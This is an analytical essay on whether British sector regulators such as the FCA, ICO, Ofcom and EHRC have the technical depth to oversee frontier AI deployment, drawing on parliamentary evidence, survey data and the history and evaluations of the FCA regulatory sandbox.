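# Can Sector Regulators Without Technical Depth Oversee Frontier AI Deployment?

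## Who regulates AI now, and what the question is

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of the day. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, and it may power both a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-taking tool. The glossary to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) defines frontier AI as models that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best existing models. The models covered by this definition therefore change as the technology advances, and anyone applying it has to be able to measure what a new model can do.

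Two kinds of company stand between such a model and the public. Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the model. Deployers, such as banks and hospitals, use it in a product or service. One company can be both. The government's glossary counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a bank that retrains a bought-in model on its own records would be a developer as well as a deployer. In Britain's case, the two are also often in different countries. Firms with headquarters in the United States and China make most of the most advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The banks and hospitals that use those models are in Britain.

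Regulators also come in two kinds. A sector regulator supervises one industry, as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does for finance. A cross-sector regulator enforces one kind of law in every industry, as the Information Commission (ICO, formerly the Information Commissioner's Office) does for data protection. Many products fall to both. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that set out Britain's policy, gives the example of a fictional insurer that wants an algorithm to set its premiums. Financial services, data protection, equality and consumer law may all apply to the insurer, so the FCA, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) could all take an interest in the same software. All three would deal with the software through the insurer, and if it runs on a model trained by another company, they would be a step further removed from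 that company.

### Britain's choice

Britain is the clearest case of a government leaving AI to its existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, ministers set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning a way to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. They asked regulators to interpret these for their own fields, using the powers they already had. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators by law to have regard to them when parliamentary time allowed, but in February 2024 they decided not to do so for the time being.

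The policy rests on the idea that government should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In the white paper's example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. If the risk lies in the use, people who know the shop or the hospital are best placed to judge it. Ministers gave this as their main reason for relying on existing regulators, and for many products it is a good one. A financial supervisor can recognise a mis-sold loan whether a salesman or a program sold it. It is less clear how much that knowledge helps when the fault lies in the underlying model.

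Ministers also argued that rigid new legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed, whereas they could revise non-statutory principles at will. This is an argument against early legislation, and it counts against a new regulator only to the extent that a regulator with powers needs an Act of Parliament. The government created a technical body without an Act that same year, when it founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

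The white paper's remaining argument was about duplication. It said a new cross-sector AI regulator "would introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. A new body might add to the overlap, but the existing system already had some, and keeping that system would not remove it. Businesses had complained to the government of a patchwork of requirements, a problem the fictional insurer was meant to illustrate. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the House of Commons technology committee warned in 2024 that the general-purpose nature of AI would also blur responsibilities between the existing regulators.

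Ministers could cite advice from the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advises the Prime Minister on conduct in public office. In 2020 it concluded that Britain did not need a specific AI regulator. Most contributors to its review had said that such a regulator would "inevitably overlap with existing regulations" and that the risks differed too much between sectors. But because AI is complex, the committee made its advice conditional on having a central, independent body to guide the regulators, and it proposed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory unit, for this role.

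The Committee on Standards in Public Life (2023) gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models, the text-generating systems behind most chatbots. It stood by its earlier principles but acknowledged that its evidence predated the widespread use of these models and might no longer be comprehensive. The role of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation remained unclear, and the committee now judged that most regulators lacked the expertise and resources to respond to generative AI. Its evidence had also come from the public sector, where healthcare practitioners felt confident about AI because medicine already had professional standards for testing new technology. Policing had no such framework, and the submissions suggested that it was more typical than healthcare, so the success of relying on sector regulators is limited by the quality of each sector's existing regulation.

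In a white paper case study, the UK government also accepted that large language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", and that a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product built on it. It still thought it premature to act. In February 2024 it set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, alongside sector regulators' rules on use, and said it would legislate once it was confident that this was right.

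### The thirteen regulators

In the same month, ministers wrote to a group of regulators and asked each to publish its strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. The letters asked what steps each had taken, what AI risks it saw in its field, how its current capability compared with what it thought it needed, and what it planned to do over the next twelve months. Thirteen replied, and the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) collects their replies.

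Nine of the thirteen regulate a particular sector. The Bank of England and the FCA cover finance, Ofcom covers communications, and Ofgem covers gas and electricity. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the Office for Nuclear Regulation cover the fields they are named for. Ofsted inspects schools and children's services, Ofqual oversees examinations, and the Legal Services Board oversees the regulation of lawyers. The other four work across the economy: the ICO on data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on competition and consumer law, the EHRC on equality, and the Health and Safety Executive on safety at work. Some accounts count fourteen because ministers also asked the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which sits inside a government department. The list includes no police regulator and no body whose main job is to examine AI models.

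The arrangement was still in place in December 2026. On 20 November the government responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had called for a single AI regulator, by stressing the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before a national AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). But the government has not ruled out change. In September a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms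 (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

### Sandboxes, hubs, forums and technical authorities

Sector regulators have to learn about frontier AI to oversee it, and governments have mostly used a few kinds of scheme to help them.

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a new product on real customers for a limited time, supervised by a regulator and often with some rules relaxed. The firm finds out whether the product works and is lawful, and the regulator, in principle, sees a new technology before it reaches the whole market.

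At an innovation hub, a regulator's staff answer firms' questions about how the rules apply to new products. The staff do not relax any rules and do not have to monitor tests.

Sandboxes and hubs are easy to confuse because officials have used the word "sandbox" for both. In 2023, the UK government promised an AI sandbox, then said it preferred to begin with a model in which experts give firms customised advice, which is a hub. Readers therefore need to check which of the two a claim about what "sandboxes" achieve concerns.

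Regulators use a joint forum to share knowledge and keep their rules consistent, while each keeps its own powers. The main British example is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom formed in July 2020 and the FCA later joined. With government funding, the DRCF then piloted an innovation hub, the AI and Digital Hub, in which the four regulators jointly advised firms.

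A dedicated technical authority is a public body whose main job is to evaluate advanced AI, with or without enforcement powers. The British example is AISI, which tests frontier models and publishes research but has no regulatory powers.

### Four things a regulator may lack

It is common to say that regulators are not equipped for AI. This can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which.

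A regulator may lack skill, meaning that nobody on its staff can test a model or judge someone else's test. The government surveyed regulators for the white paper and found potential gaps in technical expertise at many but not all of them. Regulators can fill such gaps by recruiting and training staff, or by borrowing experts from elsewhere.

A regulator may lack access to the models. AISI has specialists who know how to test a frontier model, but it sees new models before release only because developers agree to show them. More training would not solve this problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or the disclosure of incidents.

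A regulator may lack legal power. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* describes the evidence that officials from Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC gave to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. The three regulators' powers apply to AI only when someone uses it, and none of them can refuse a new AI product or make it wait for approval. Ofcom also explained that it cannot regulate the spread of misinformation on social media, because Parliament chose to leave legal but harmful content out of the Online Safety Act except where it harms children, a limit only Parliament can change.

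Or a regulator may lack money. At the same session, the chair of the EHRC, whose budget had not changed since 2012, called resources the greatest hurdle. The regulators thought equality law already covered most AI discrimination, but they could afford to enforce it only after the discrimination had happened.

These shortages overlap in practice. Money can buy some skill, and a legal power can bring access. The ICO, for instance, expects to be able to compel technical audits under the Data (Use and Access) Act, according to Holmes (2026), a peer who campaigns for an AI bill, but someone at the ICO would still have to understand the audits. Distinguishing the shortages still helps in judging the schemes above, since none of them addresses all four. A sandbox may teach a regulator's staff something, and it lets them see one deployer's product with that firm's consent, but it does not give them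 access to a developer's laboratory. A forum can spread whatever skill its members already have. Neither can give a regulator a power that Parliament has withheld.

### The two questions

The first question is whether sandboxes and forums build regulators' expertise or mainly serve industry. They may well do both, since firms probably wouldn't apply to schemes that did nothing for them. Regulators benefit if they make lasting gains in what they know or can do, visible in their staff, rules, tests or enforcement. These gains are harder to observe than the benefits to a firm, which can show up in the money it raises or the time it takes to reach the market, so a popular scheme could be mistaken for one that teaches regulators something. Regulators who work closely with firms may also come to share those firms' views. The question is somewhat urgent in Britain, where the government announced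 a Regulating for Growth Bill in May 2026 that would expand the use of sandboxes, including for AI, as Bacudo (2026) reported in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*.

The second question is what follows for the choice between sector regulators and a dedicated technical authority. If regulators learn a good deal from these schemes, and if what they learn about a lending algorithm or a diagnostic tool carries over to frontier models, the case for leaving AI with them is stronger. If they learn little, the expertise has to come from somewhere else. The answer to the first question cannot settle the second on its own, because a sector regulator with excellent staff might still have no power over a developer in California, and a technical authority that understood the model perfectly might know little about how a hospital ward or a trading desk would use it. One body could test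 the models while sector regulators police their use, but it would then matter a great deal who can compel whom to hand over what.

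## What technical depth is, and how much of it regulators have

Technical depth means the staff, tools and access that a regulator needs to test a model itself or to judge tests that someone else has run. A regulator can have some parts of it without others, though critics of sector regulators sometimes talk as if a body either has it or lacks it. Some parts cost much less than others, and a regulator may need only the cheaper ones, depending on what it is trying to find out.

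### The parts of technical depth

The easiest part of technical depth to acquire is the ability to ask a firm the right questions. If a bank has a new AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, a supervisor would want to know what the bank tested before launch, what the agent can do without a human's approval, how staff would notice it going wrong and how they would switch it off. Supervisors don't need to program to ask these questions, but they do need to know enough to recognise an evasive answer.

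Judging a firm's test results is harder. Suppose the bank reports 1,000 test conversations without a serious error. By a common statistical rule of thumb, n independent tests with no failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n, or 0.3% here. A bank that handles a million conversations a year could therefore still make as many as 3,000 serious errors. Someone who has never run such a test may not think to ask other relevant questions, such as who wrote the test conversations, whether they included customers who were confused, in debt or writing in a second language, and whether a person or another model marked the answers.

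To run its own tests, a regulator needs staff who can write them, computing power, and a working copy of the agent that isn't connected to anyone's money. It can then check a firm's results directly instead of judging whether to believe them.

Regulators can have different levels of access to a model. Anyone can pay to use the public version of most frontier models. If a bank has added its own instructions and customer data to a model, only the bank can show a regulator that version. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model or one without its safeguards, which testers need to see everything the model can do.

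Technical depth depends on keeping staff. Models and the methods for testing them change every few months, so a regulator that trains a specialist and loses her to a bank a year later more or less has to start again.

### One bank, five questions

Suppose a British bank deploys a customer-facing AI agent. It runs on a frontier model that the bank rents from an American developer, and it can discuss a customer's account, block a lost card and agree a repayment plan. The FCA supervises how the bank treats its customers, and the Bank of England supervises the bank's financial soundness. Overseeing the agent raises five questions, which require quite different expertise to answer.

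| Question | Skill | Access | Legal power | Can financial regulators answer it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bank treat customers fairly? | Statistics, knowledge of lending and consumer law | The agent's conversations and what came of them | Over the bank | Largely |
| Does the agent hold up against hostile inputs? | Security testing of AI agents | A test copy of the bank's agent | Over the bank, and over the developer if the fault lies in the model | In part |
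| What changes when the developer updates the model? | Repeated testing, statistics | Old and new versions, and notice of the change | Over the bank, and over the developer to compel notice | In part |
| Could many banks using the same model fail together? | Stress-testing of the financial system | Every bank's list of suppliers | Over all the banks and the suppliers they share | Largely, with the Treasury |
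| Is the model dangerous whatever the bank does with it? | Specialists in fields such as biology and cyber-attack | The model before release, with safeguards off | Over the developer | No |

The regulators have experience overseeing fairness. In oral evidence to the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025) inquiry, David Geale, who runs payments and digital finance at the FCA, said he would not expect his supervisors to examine a model, because "they are not coders". They look at what the bank designed the product to do, its results and the bank's controls. The consumer duty, a set of FCA rules, requires firms to test whether customers get the outcomes they should, and the senior managers regime makes a named person answerable if they do not.

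This can work without anyone examining the model's internals. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the EHRC, cited a Home Office report on the facial recognition software that searches the police national database in her evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The software's rate of false matches reached 9.9% for black women, an error that testers can measure from the matches alone. The FCA has done similar work on mortgages and on insurance, where it found no evidence of systemic bias. But regulators see bad outcomes only after customers have suffered them. Asked whether the FCA would notice a rogue piece of data entering a model, Geale said it would not and would look for odd results instead.

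Hostile inputs are a security problem. A fraudster might type a message disguised as an instruction from the bank, or hide one in a document that the agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it. The 3/n rule does not help, because attackers do not pick their inputs at random and keep trying until something works. The bank therefore needs testers who behave like attackers, and the regulator needs at least a few people who know what a serious attempt looks like. The FCA could press the bank to do this testing, and if it had doubts it could escalate to a skilled person review, in which an outside expert examines the firm. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) lists such reviews among the steps that come before formal enforcement. The bank can fix weaknesses in its own set-up, but others will lie in the model. Only the developer can fix those, and every hospital and retailer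 using the model will share them.

When the developer updates the model, the bank's agent may behave differently even though the bank has changed nothing. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, told the Treasury Committee that knowing when a model has changed is key, and among the hardest things to control. The bank can repeat its tests on the new version, but detecting a change can take thousands of conversations. If a bank ran 2,000 conversations on each version and counted 20 failures before the update and 30 after it, chance could easily explain the rise. If it ran 10,000 on each and the failure rates were the same, it would count 100 failures before and 150 after, and chance would be a poor explanation.

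The bank can run such tests only if the developer warns it in time and keeps the old version available for a while. A regulator can insist that the bank seek these terms in its contract but not that the developer grant them, and a small bank has little bargaining power. The problem also arises in aviation. In their letter *AI-driven innovation*, three cabinet ministers (Alexander, Kendall and Kyle, 2026) asked the aviation regulator to make its approvals work for products that are regularly updated after approval.

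No single bank can tell whether many banks could fail together, because none knows what the others have bought. On this question, sector regulators have a real advantage over any laboratory that tests models. An outage at one developer could stop the AI agents of a dozen banks from working at once, or one bad update could lead them all to give the same poor advice about savings. Jonathan Hall, who sits on the Bank of England committee that monitors risks to the whole financial system, told MPs that firms often choose what suits them rather than the system. He cited joint surveys by the Bank and the FCA in 2022 and 2024, between which the three largest suppliers' share of the models in use almost doubled, to 45%. The top three cloud computing suppliers still had almost 75%.

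The Bank already runs stress tests that assume the loss of a supplier and examine how fast firms recover. It has also run a system-wide exercise, though not yet with an AI scenario. Since 2024 the financial regulators have been able to supervise suppliers on which the whole system depends, but only once a Treasury minister designates them. In this example, that is the only way a financial regulator might gain power over a developer.

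The last question has little to do with banking. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems whether or not the bank had rented it. Testing for this takes specialists, a version of the model with its safeguards off and, ideally, access before release. The FCA's rules cover only the bank. Ofcom's powers are also limited to deployment, and Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's work with AISI is very helpful for that reason. The ICO's remit does extend to model training where personal data are involved, but William Malcolm of the ICO accepted that there were open questions about foundation models, the large models on which others build products. Criminals can also use the same model to attack the bank.

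### What financial regulators reported in 2026

The fullest international evidence on regulators' technical depth comes from finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), whose partners included the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. The respondents, which operate in 151 jurisdictions between them, were 352 financial firms (more than half of them fintechs), 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks or other authorities. They volunteered and assessed themselves. Organisations with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true picture may be somewhat worse than the results suggest. It may also be somewhat better in Britain, because 79 of the 130 authorities were in emerging and developing economies,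 where budgets are tighter.

When asked what constrained their own use of AI, about 48% of the authorities named a lack of training and capacity building, 47% a lack of talent, and 45% technology and infrastructure. These figures don't directly measure how well the authorities can oversee AI. Using AI and overseeing it are related, since an authority that cannot hire someone to build an internal tool will probably struggle to hire someone to test a bank's. But a regulator could judge other people's models competently while running none itself.

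The authorities' priorities are a better guide. When asked what oversight of AI most needs, 79% of authorities chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments, tying it with clearer guidance as their top choice. Only 44% of firms and 47% of vendors chose this investment. Firms mostly want to know what the rules are and care less about whether the regulator can check compliance.

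The weakest results concern what authorities know about their own markets. Only 24% collect data on how firms are adopting AI, and 43% neither do so nor plan to within two years. The survey has figures that bear on three of the five questions about the bank:

- On fairness, 5% of authorities collect data on discrimination or systemic bias, and 59% have no plans to. Among 263 firms that answered a similar question, 65% did not monitor their models for bias.
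- On hostile inputs, 13% collect data on AI-related cyber risks and defences.
- On banks failing together, 18% collect data on dependence on outside AI suppliers, and 5% on AI-driven correlations in markets.

Supervision by outcomes assumes that somebody is measuring the outcomes, and the fairness figures cast doubt on that. And if the authorities do not know which suppliers banks depend on, nobody does. Closing this gap does not take machine-learning engineers. A supervisor can ask each bank for a list of its AI suppliers, and the Bank of England and the FCA have been asking for some time, as their surveys show.

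The firms' answers suggest why the list matters. OpenAI's models were in use at 76% of financial firms, Google's at 57% and Anthropic's at 35%. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that 69% of all respondents, including regulators and vendors, relied on OpenAI. The firms' shares add up to more than 100%, so many use several suppliers and might be able to switch if one failed. A firm can also use a model without depending on it, as when a bank uses one to draft memos. Even so, a flaw in one of the most widely used models could affect most financial firms at once.

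Many regulators are customers of the same companies. Of the authorities worldwide that responded, 48% use OpenAI's models and 24% use no foundation model. Mutton told MPs that the Bank of England learns about AI by using it. That seems right, and if so, the 24% are missing the easiest way to learn.

### Staff, pay and money in Britain

British regulators differ a good deal in technical depth. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Ofcom had hired around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. He said the pace of change was a challenge that Ofcom had the resources to meet. Sixty specialists could certainly judge test results and run some tests. They also have a lot of work, since the online safety duties Ofcom enforces apply, by its own estimate, to about 150,000 services, and those are only part of its remit.

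The FCA had 5,510 staff at the end of March 2026, of whom 578 worked in data, technology and innovation, up from 552 a year earlier, according to Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510*. The 578 are a whole division, so presumably far fewer could test a frontier model. Jessica Rusu, then the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the Treasury Committee that she had doubled the size of her team in four years and that every colleague had received AI training. This training helps supervisors ask the right questions, but it will not enable them to test an agent, and the FCA does not intend it to. The FCA also regulates around 50,000 firms, so it could not test all their agents anyway.

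Workforce growth and "market rates for technical expertise" have pushed up the ICO's staff costs, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* page. The ICO can also get expertise without hiring it by using its new power to compel technical audits, because a third party will write the report and the firm under investigation will pay for it, as Malcolm explained. He expects the audits to let the ICO "look under the hood" of models. The ICO's recent upheavals are unlikely to have made recruitment easier. The commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June 2026 while the ICO was becoming a body with a board, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. The new government then abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) less than a week after the department announced seven members of that board.

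The EHRC is by far the poorest of these bodies. Its frozen budget stood at £17.1 million in February 2026, which Stephenson called a cut of 35% over ten years. The FCA's staff costs alone are more than thirty times as large, at £539.7 million. Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC has the power to examine the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, but too little capacity to use that power. She added that the government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before its spending review, but did not do so with the EHRC.

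Pay makes this harder. Average pay at the FCA was £73,002 in 2025/26, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA CEO's pay and pension package rises to £559,000*. Banks and AI developers want to hire the same people to build agents that a regulator would want to test them, and, unlike the ICO, they do not have to follow civil service pay guidance. The FCA is better placed than most regulators to compete, since its pay scale for senior staff runs well above that average. Still, a regulator that cannot match market pay has to rely on specialists valuing the work, or accept that they will leave after a few years.

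Central government has offered only a little money for this purpose. In February 2024 ministers announced a £10 million package to boost regulators' AI capabilities (Global Data Review, *UK government clarifies how regulators can apply AI principles*). If the thirteen regulators that published AI strategies that spring had shared it equally, each would have received about £770,000, enough to employ roughly ten people for a year at the FCA's average pay, not counting pensions or computers.

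The next fund was smaller, at £2.7 million. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced it in September 2025 to help regulators pilot AI, according to Computing's *Peter Kyle pushes for AI regulation overhaul to boost UK business*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation received £261,028 for a seven-month project on computer vision and data classification in nuclear installations, for which it planned to use a sandbox (ONR, 2025). The largest known grant from the fund gave the DRCF £800,000 to build a digital library that helps innovators find out which rules apply to them (DRCF, 2025), which did little for anyone's ability to test a model. In their January 2026 letter to the aviation regulator, ministers asked for an AI plan by May and an annual report on growth, but offered no money. Government spending on testing frontier models has gone mainly to AISI, whose budget is many times larger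 than these grants.

### Judging other people's evidence

Defenders of the present system reasonably reply that companies produce the evidence and regulators judge it. Medicines regulators do not run clinical trials, and aviation authorities do not build aircraft. Mutton made the same point about banking. The Bank of England cannot check every position in a trading book, so it checks the framework around the book and holds managers accountable for it. He did not think it realistic, or even appropriate, to train every supervisor to interrogate an AI model. The Bank needs enough specialists to properly discuss a firm's critical choices of model and data.

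If that is right, running one's own tests, the most expensive part of technical depth, matters less than it seems, and a few dozen experts could support hundreds of ordinary supervisors. Geale said the FCA had already taken enforcement action against a high-cost short-term lender that did not adequately understand what its algorithm was doing and whose customers had poor outcomes. This approach seems a workable way to supervise a bank on fairness and on much of the question about hostile inputs.

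But judging evidence well depends on certain conditions, and medicine meets them better than AI does. Drug regulators and drug companies broadly agree on what makes a good trial. There is no such agreement on how to test AI agents, and a test that looked demanding last year may be easy now. A medicine also stays the same after approval, whereas the model behind the bank's agent may be replaced within the year. And a medicines regulator can refuse to approve a product until the evidence is good enough. The ICO and the EHRC can't do this with AI products, so a firm with thin evidence can launch before it has made its case.

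Bank risk models are the most worrying of the three precedents. At the Treasury Committee hearing, the MP Chris Coghlan recalled working as an auditor in New York in 2007, checking an investment bank's models of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans that the bank sold to investors. He "didn't have a clue" what was in them, and suspected that nobody at the bank did either, except perhaps the mathematicians who had built them. Hall, who worked in the markets at the time, explained that the bundles looked safe because the models assumed that borrowers in different places would not default together. When they did, he said, the heaviest losses fell on institutions that had not realised how much depended on that assumption. There was plenty of evidence to judge in 2007, but too few of the people judging it knew which number to question.

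The bank's managers may not understand its agent either. In the Bank and FCA survey, only 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they use, and 46% said they partly understood it. Hall said the required understanding should rise with the stakes. Firms rate about 70% of their current uses as low in importance, which gives regulators time. But when asked in October 2025, Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management did not have a sufficient grasp of its AI. The Treasury Committee later accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach, and they rejected the criticism (Gerace, 2026, *UK financial regulators reject AI 'wait-and-see' criticism from lawmakers*).

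Independent specialists could help make up for regulators' limited expertise by checking firms' evidence. The government wants a market for this work, which it calls AI assurance. It has set up an £11 million fund for new methods, described in the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), and committed to an assurance profession with a code of ethics, according to DSIT's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* (2025). Assurers could do much of the testing that regulators cannot afford. But they would usually depend on the firms they assess for their fees, as Coghlan's employer did, so the regulator would need people who can tell a thorough report from one that favours the firm.

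Oversight also depends on who is responsible for the evidence. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility for harm from AI on the financial firm, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. The regulators' position is traditional and means someone is always accountable, but it works less well when the firm has no evidence to provide. A bank can run its own tests for fairness and, with effort, for hostile inputs and updates. But the developer holds the evidence on whether the model itself is dangerous, and the bank can pass on only what the developer chooses to share.

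## How financial sandboxes work, and what firms gain from them

Regulatory sandboxes give regulators another source of evidence about new products. The FCA opened the first one in June 2016. Researchers have studied its effects on participating firms more closely than its effects on their customers or on the FCA itself.

### From application to exit

A start-up that has built an app for automated investment advice normally needs the FCA's authorisation to offer it in Britain. Getting authorisation takes time and money that the start-up may not want to spend before it knows whether there is demand for the app. The sandbox offers it a more limited authorisation so that it can launch on a smaller scale.

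The start-up first fills in an online form. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the sandbox team spends two to three weeks screening out ineligible applications, and a panel of senior staff takes another eight to twelve weeks to decide on the rest. Firms rejected at the initial stage get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions. The product must be for the UK market and within the FCA's remit, it must be genuinely new, and consumers must stand to gain from it. The firm must be ready to test, with a plan, enough resources and a way to compensate customers. The firm must also need the sandbox, so the FCA looks for products that do not fit easily into its existing rules and counts a large compliance team or a dedicated FCA supervisor against an applicant. A well-run firm with an ordinary product should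 therefore be turned away.

An accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to settle its test plan. In its application guide, the FCA asks what hypothesis the firm wants to check, what it will compare the results with, and how it would wind the test down early. It also asks how many customers would give a meaningful result without exposing too many people to the risks.

Every firm must have an exit plan, and the other safeguards depend on the product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), which covers the first two rounds of tests, gives several examples. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the home's value interest-free, so the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the homes did not sell. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee refunds if the money went missing. In one test of automated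 advice, customers received the algorithm's report at once, but the firm told them not to act on it until a human adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the proposal that launched the scheme, describes four legal tools:

- With a restricted authorisation, the FCA permits a firm to carry out the agreed test and nothing more. It can lift the restrictions later without a fresh application for authorisation.
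- With individual guidance, the FCA tells a firm how it interprets a rule in that firm's case, and will not take action against a firm that follows the guidance.
- With a waiver, the FCA suspends or changes one of its own rules for the firm, if the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose.
- With a no-enforcement letter, the FCA promises not to take action over the test if the firm keeps to the agreed conditions. The FCA can still close the test, and the firm is still liable to its customers.

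In the early rounds, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool. A firm with this permission must still meet the requirements for authorisation, in proportion to the size of its test, so the sandbox relaxes fewer rules than it is reputed to.

Tests usually last about six months. The firm then has three months to send the FCA a final report. If the test went well, it can apply to have the restrictions removed. The FCA first ran the sandbox in cohorts, admitting five between November 2016 and April 2019. Firms can now apply at any time, but the FCA says in its *Innovation Insights* that it plans to use cohorts more often because they produce comparable evidence. It has begun with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value.

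### What regulators wanted from it

The FCA hoped the sandbox would shorten the time and perhaps cut the cost of bringing a product to market, make it easier for innovators to raise money, get more products tested and launched, and let the FCA work with firms on safeguards for customers. The first three benefit firms most directly, though the FCA expected customers to gain in turn from more choice and lower prices. The FCA later described insight into the market as a benefit, but its initial aims did not include teaching its own staff about new technology.

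It also wanted Britain to remain Europe's leading centre for fintech, the use of new technology in financial services. Its figures for the effects of regulatory uncertainty came from other industries, mainly medical technology and drugs. In those industries, uncertainty seemed to lengthen the time to market by about a third and cut companies' valuations by about 15%.

Other countries copied the scheme quickly. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) reported that around 50 countries had a sandbox, and *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. Many governments hoped to develop their own fintech industries, and most of them made the decision with little more to go on than the FCA's own account of its first year.

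### The FCA's review of the first year

In its 2017 review, the FCA judged the sandbox an early success. It had accepted 50 of 146 applications, and 41 firms had tested or were testing their products. The table groups the review's main claims by who benefited.

| What the FCA reported | Who benefited | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch | Firms | How many would have launched anyway |
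| At least 40% of the firms that completed tests received investment during or after them | Firms | How much similar firms raised outside the sandbox |
| About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business model significantly before launch | Firms, and perhaps future customers | Whether the new models served customers better |
| Every test kept to the standard safeguards, and one firm used its exit plan successfully | Customers in the tests | Whether customers lost money or complained |
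| One firm sent money to South Africa at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative | Customers in the test | Prices after launch |
| Insights from tests could inform supervision and policy | The FCA | What the FCA changed as a result |

The claims about firms are the most precise, but they rest on small numbers. Cohorts averaged around 25 firms, and the 40% that received investment was probably seven or eight companies. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the sandbox had helped them or whether the FCA had chosen firms that investors already liked. The FCA thought it was too early to draw robust conclusions about the effect on competition.

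The review acknowledged limits on what the sandbox could do for firms. Nine of the 50 firms never tested, some because they could not find a partner. Banks refused accounts to several firms, especially those using digital currencies, even though the firms were in the sandbox. Most start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test. *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018), a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, found that users broadly supported the sandbox but had trouble finding clients to test on and wanted more clarity about the point of exit.

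### Whether sandbox firms raise more money

Cornelli and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bank for International Settlements, tried to make the missing comparison. They took records of fundraising deals between the start of 2014 and mid-2019 from PitchBook, a commercial database. They excluded firms with incomplete records and those that belonged to large companies such as HSBC, which left 56 sandbox firms, about half of those admitted.

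The difficulty is that the FCA picks the firms, so sandbox firms might raise more money simply because they are better. The study deals with this in two ways. One compares firms that have already entered with firms that will enter in a later cohort. In early 2018, for example, a firm from the December 2017 cohort had entered the sandbox and a firm from the July 2018 cohort had not, but the FCA would choose both. The other compares 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintechs that never entered and that match them on age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. In both cases the calculation is roughly:

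log(1 + amount raised) = β × entered + firm effect + quarter effect + error

Here "entered" is 0 before a firm joins the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The firm effect controls for anything constant about a firm, such as its founders' talent, and the quarter effect controls for anything that affects all firms at once, such as a boom in venture capital. β measures the extra money associated with entry. It was about 15% in every comparison the researchers used, which they estimated at roughly $700,000 for an average deal. The chance that a firm would raise any money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%, which is the source of the often-quoted 50% increase.

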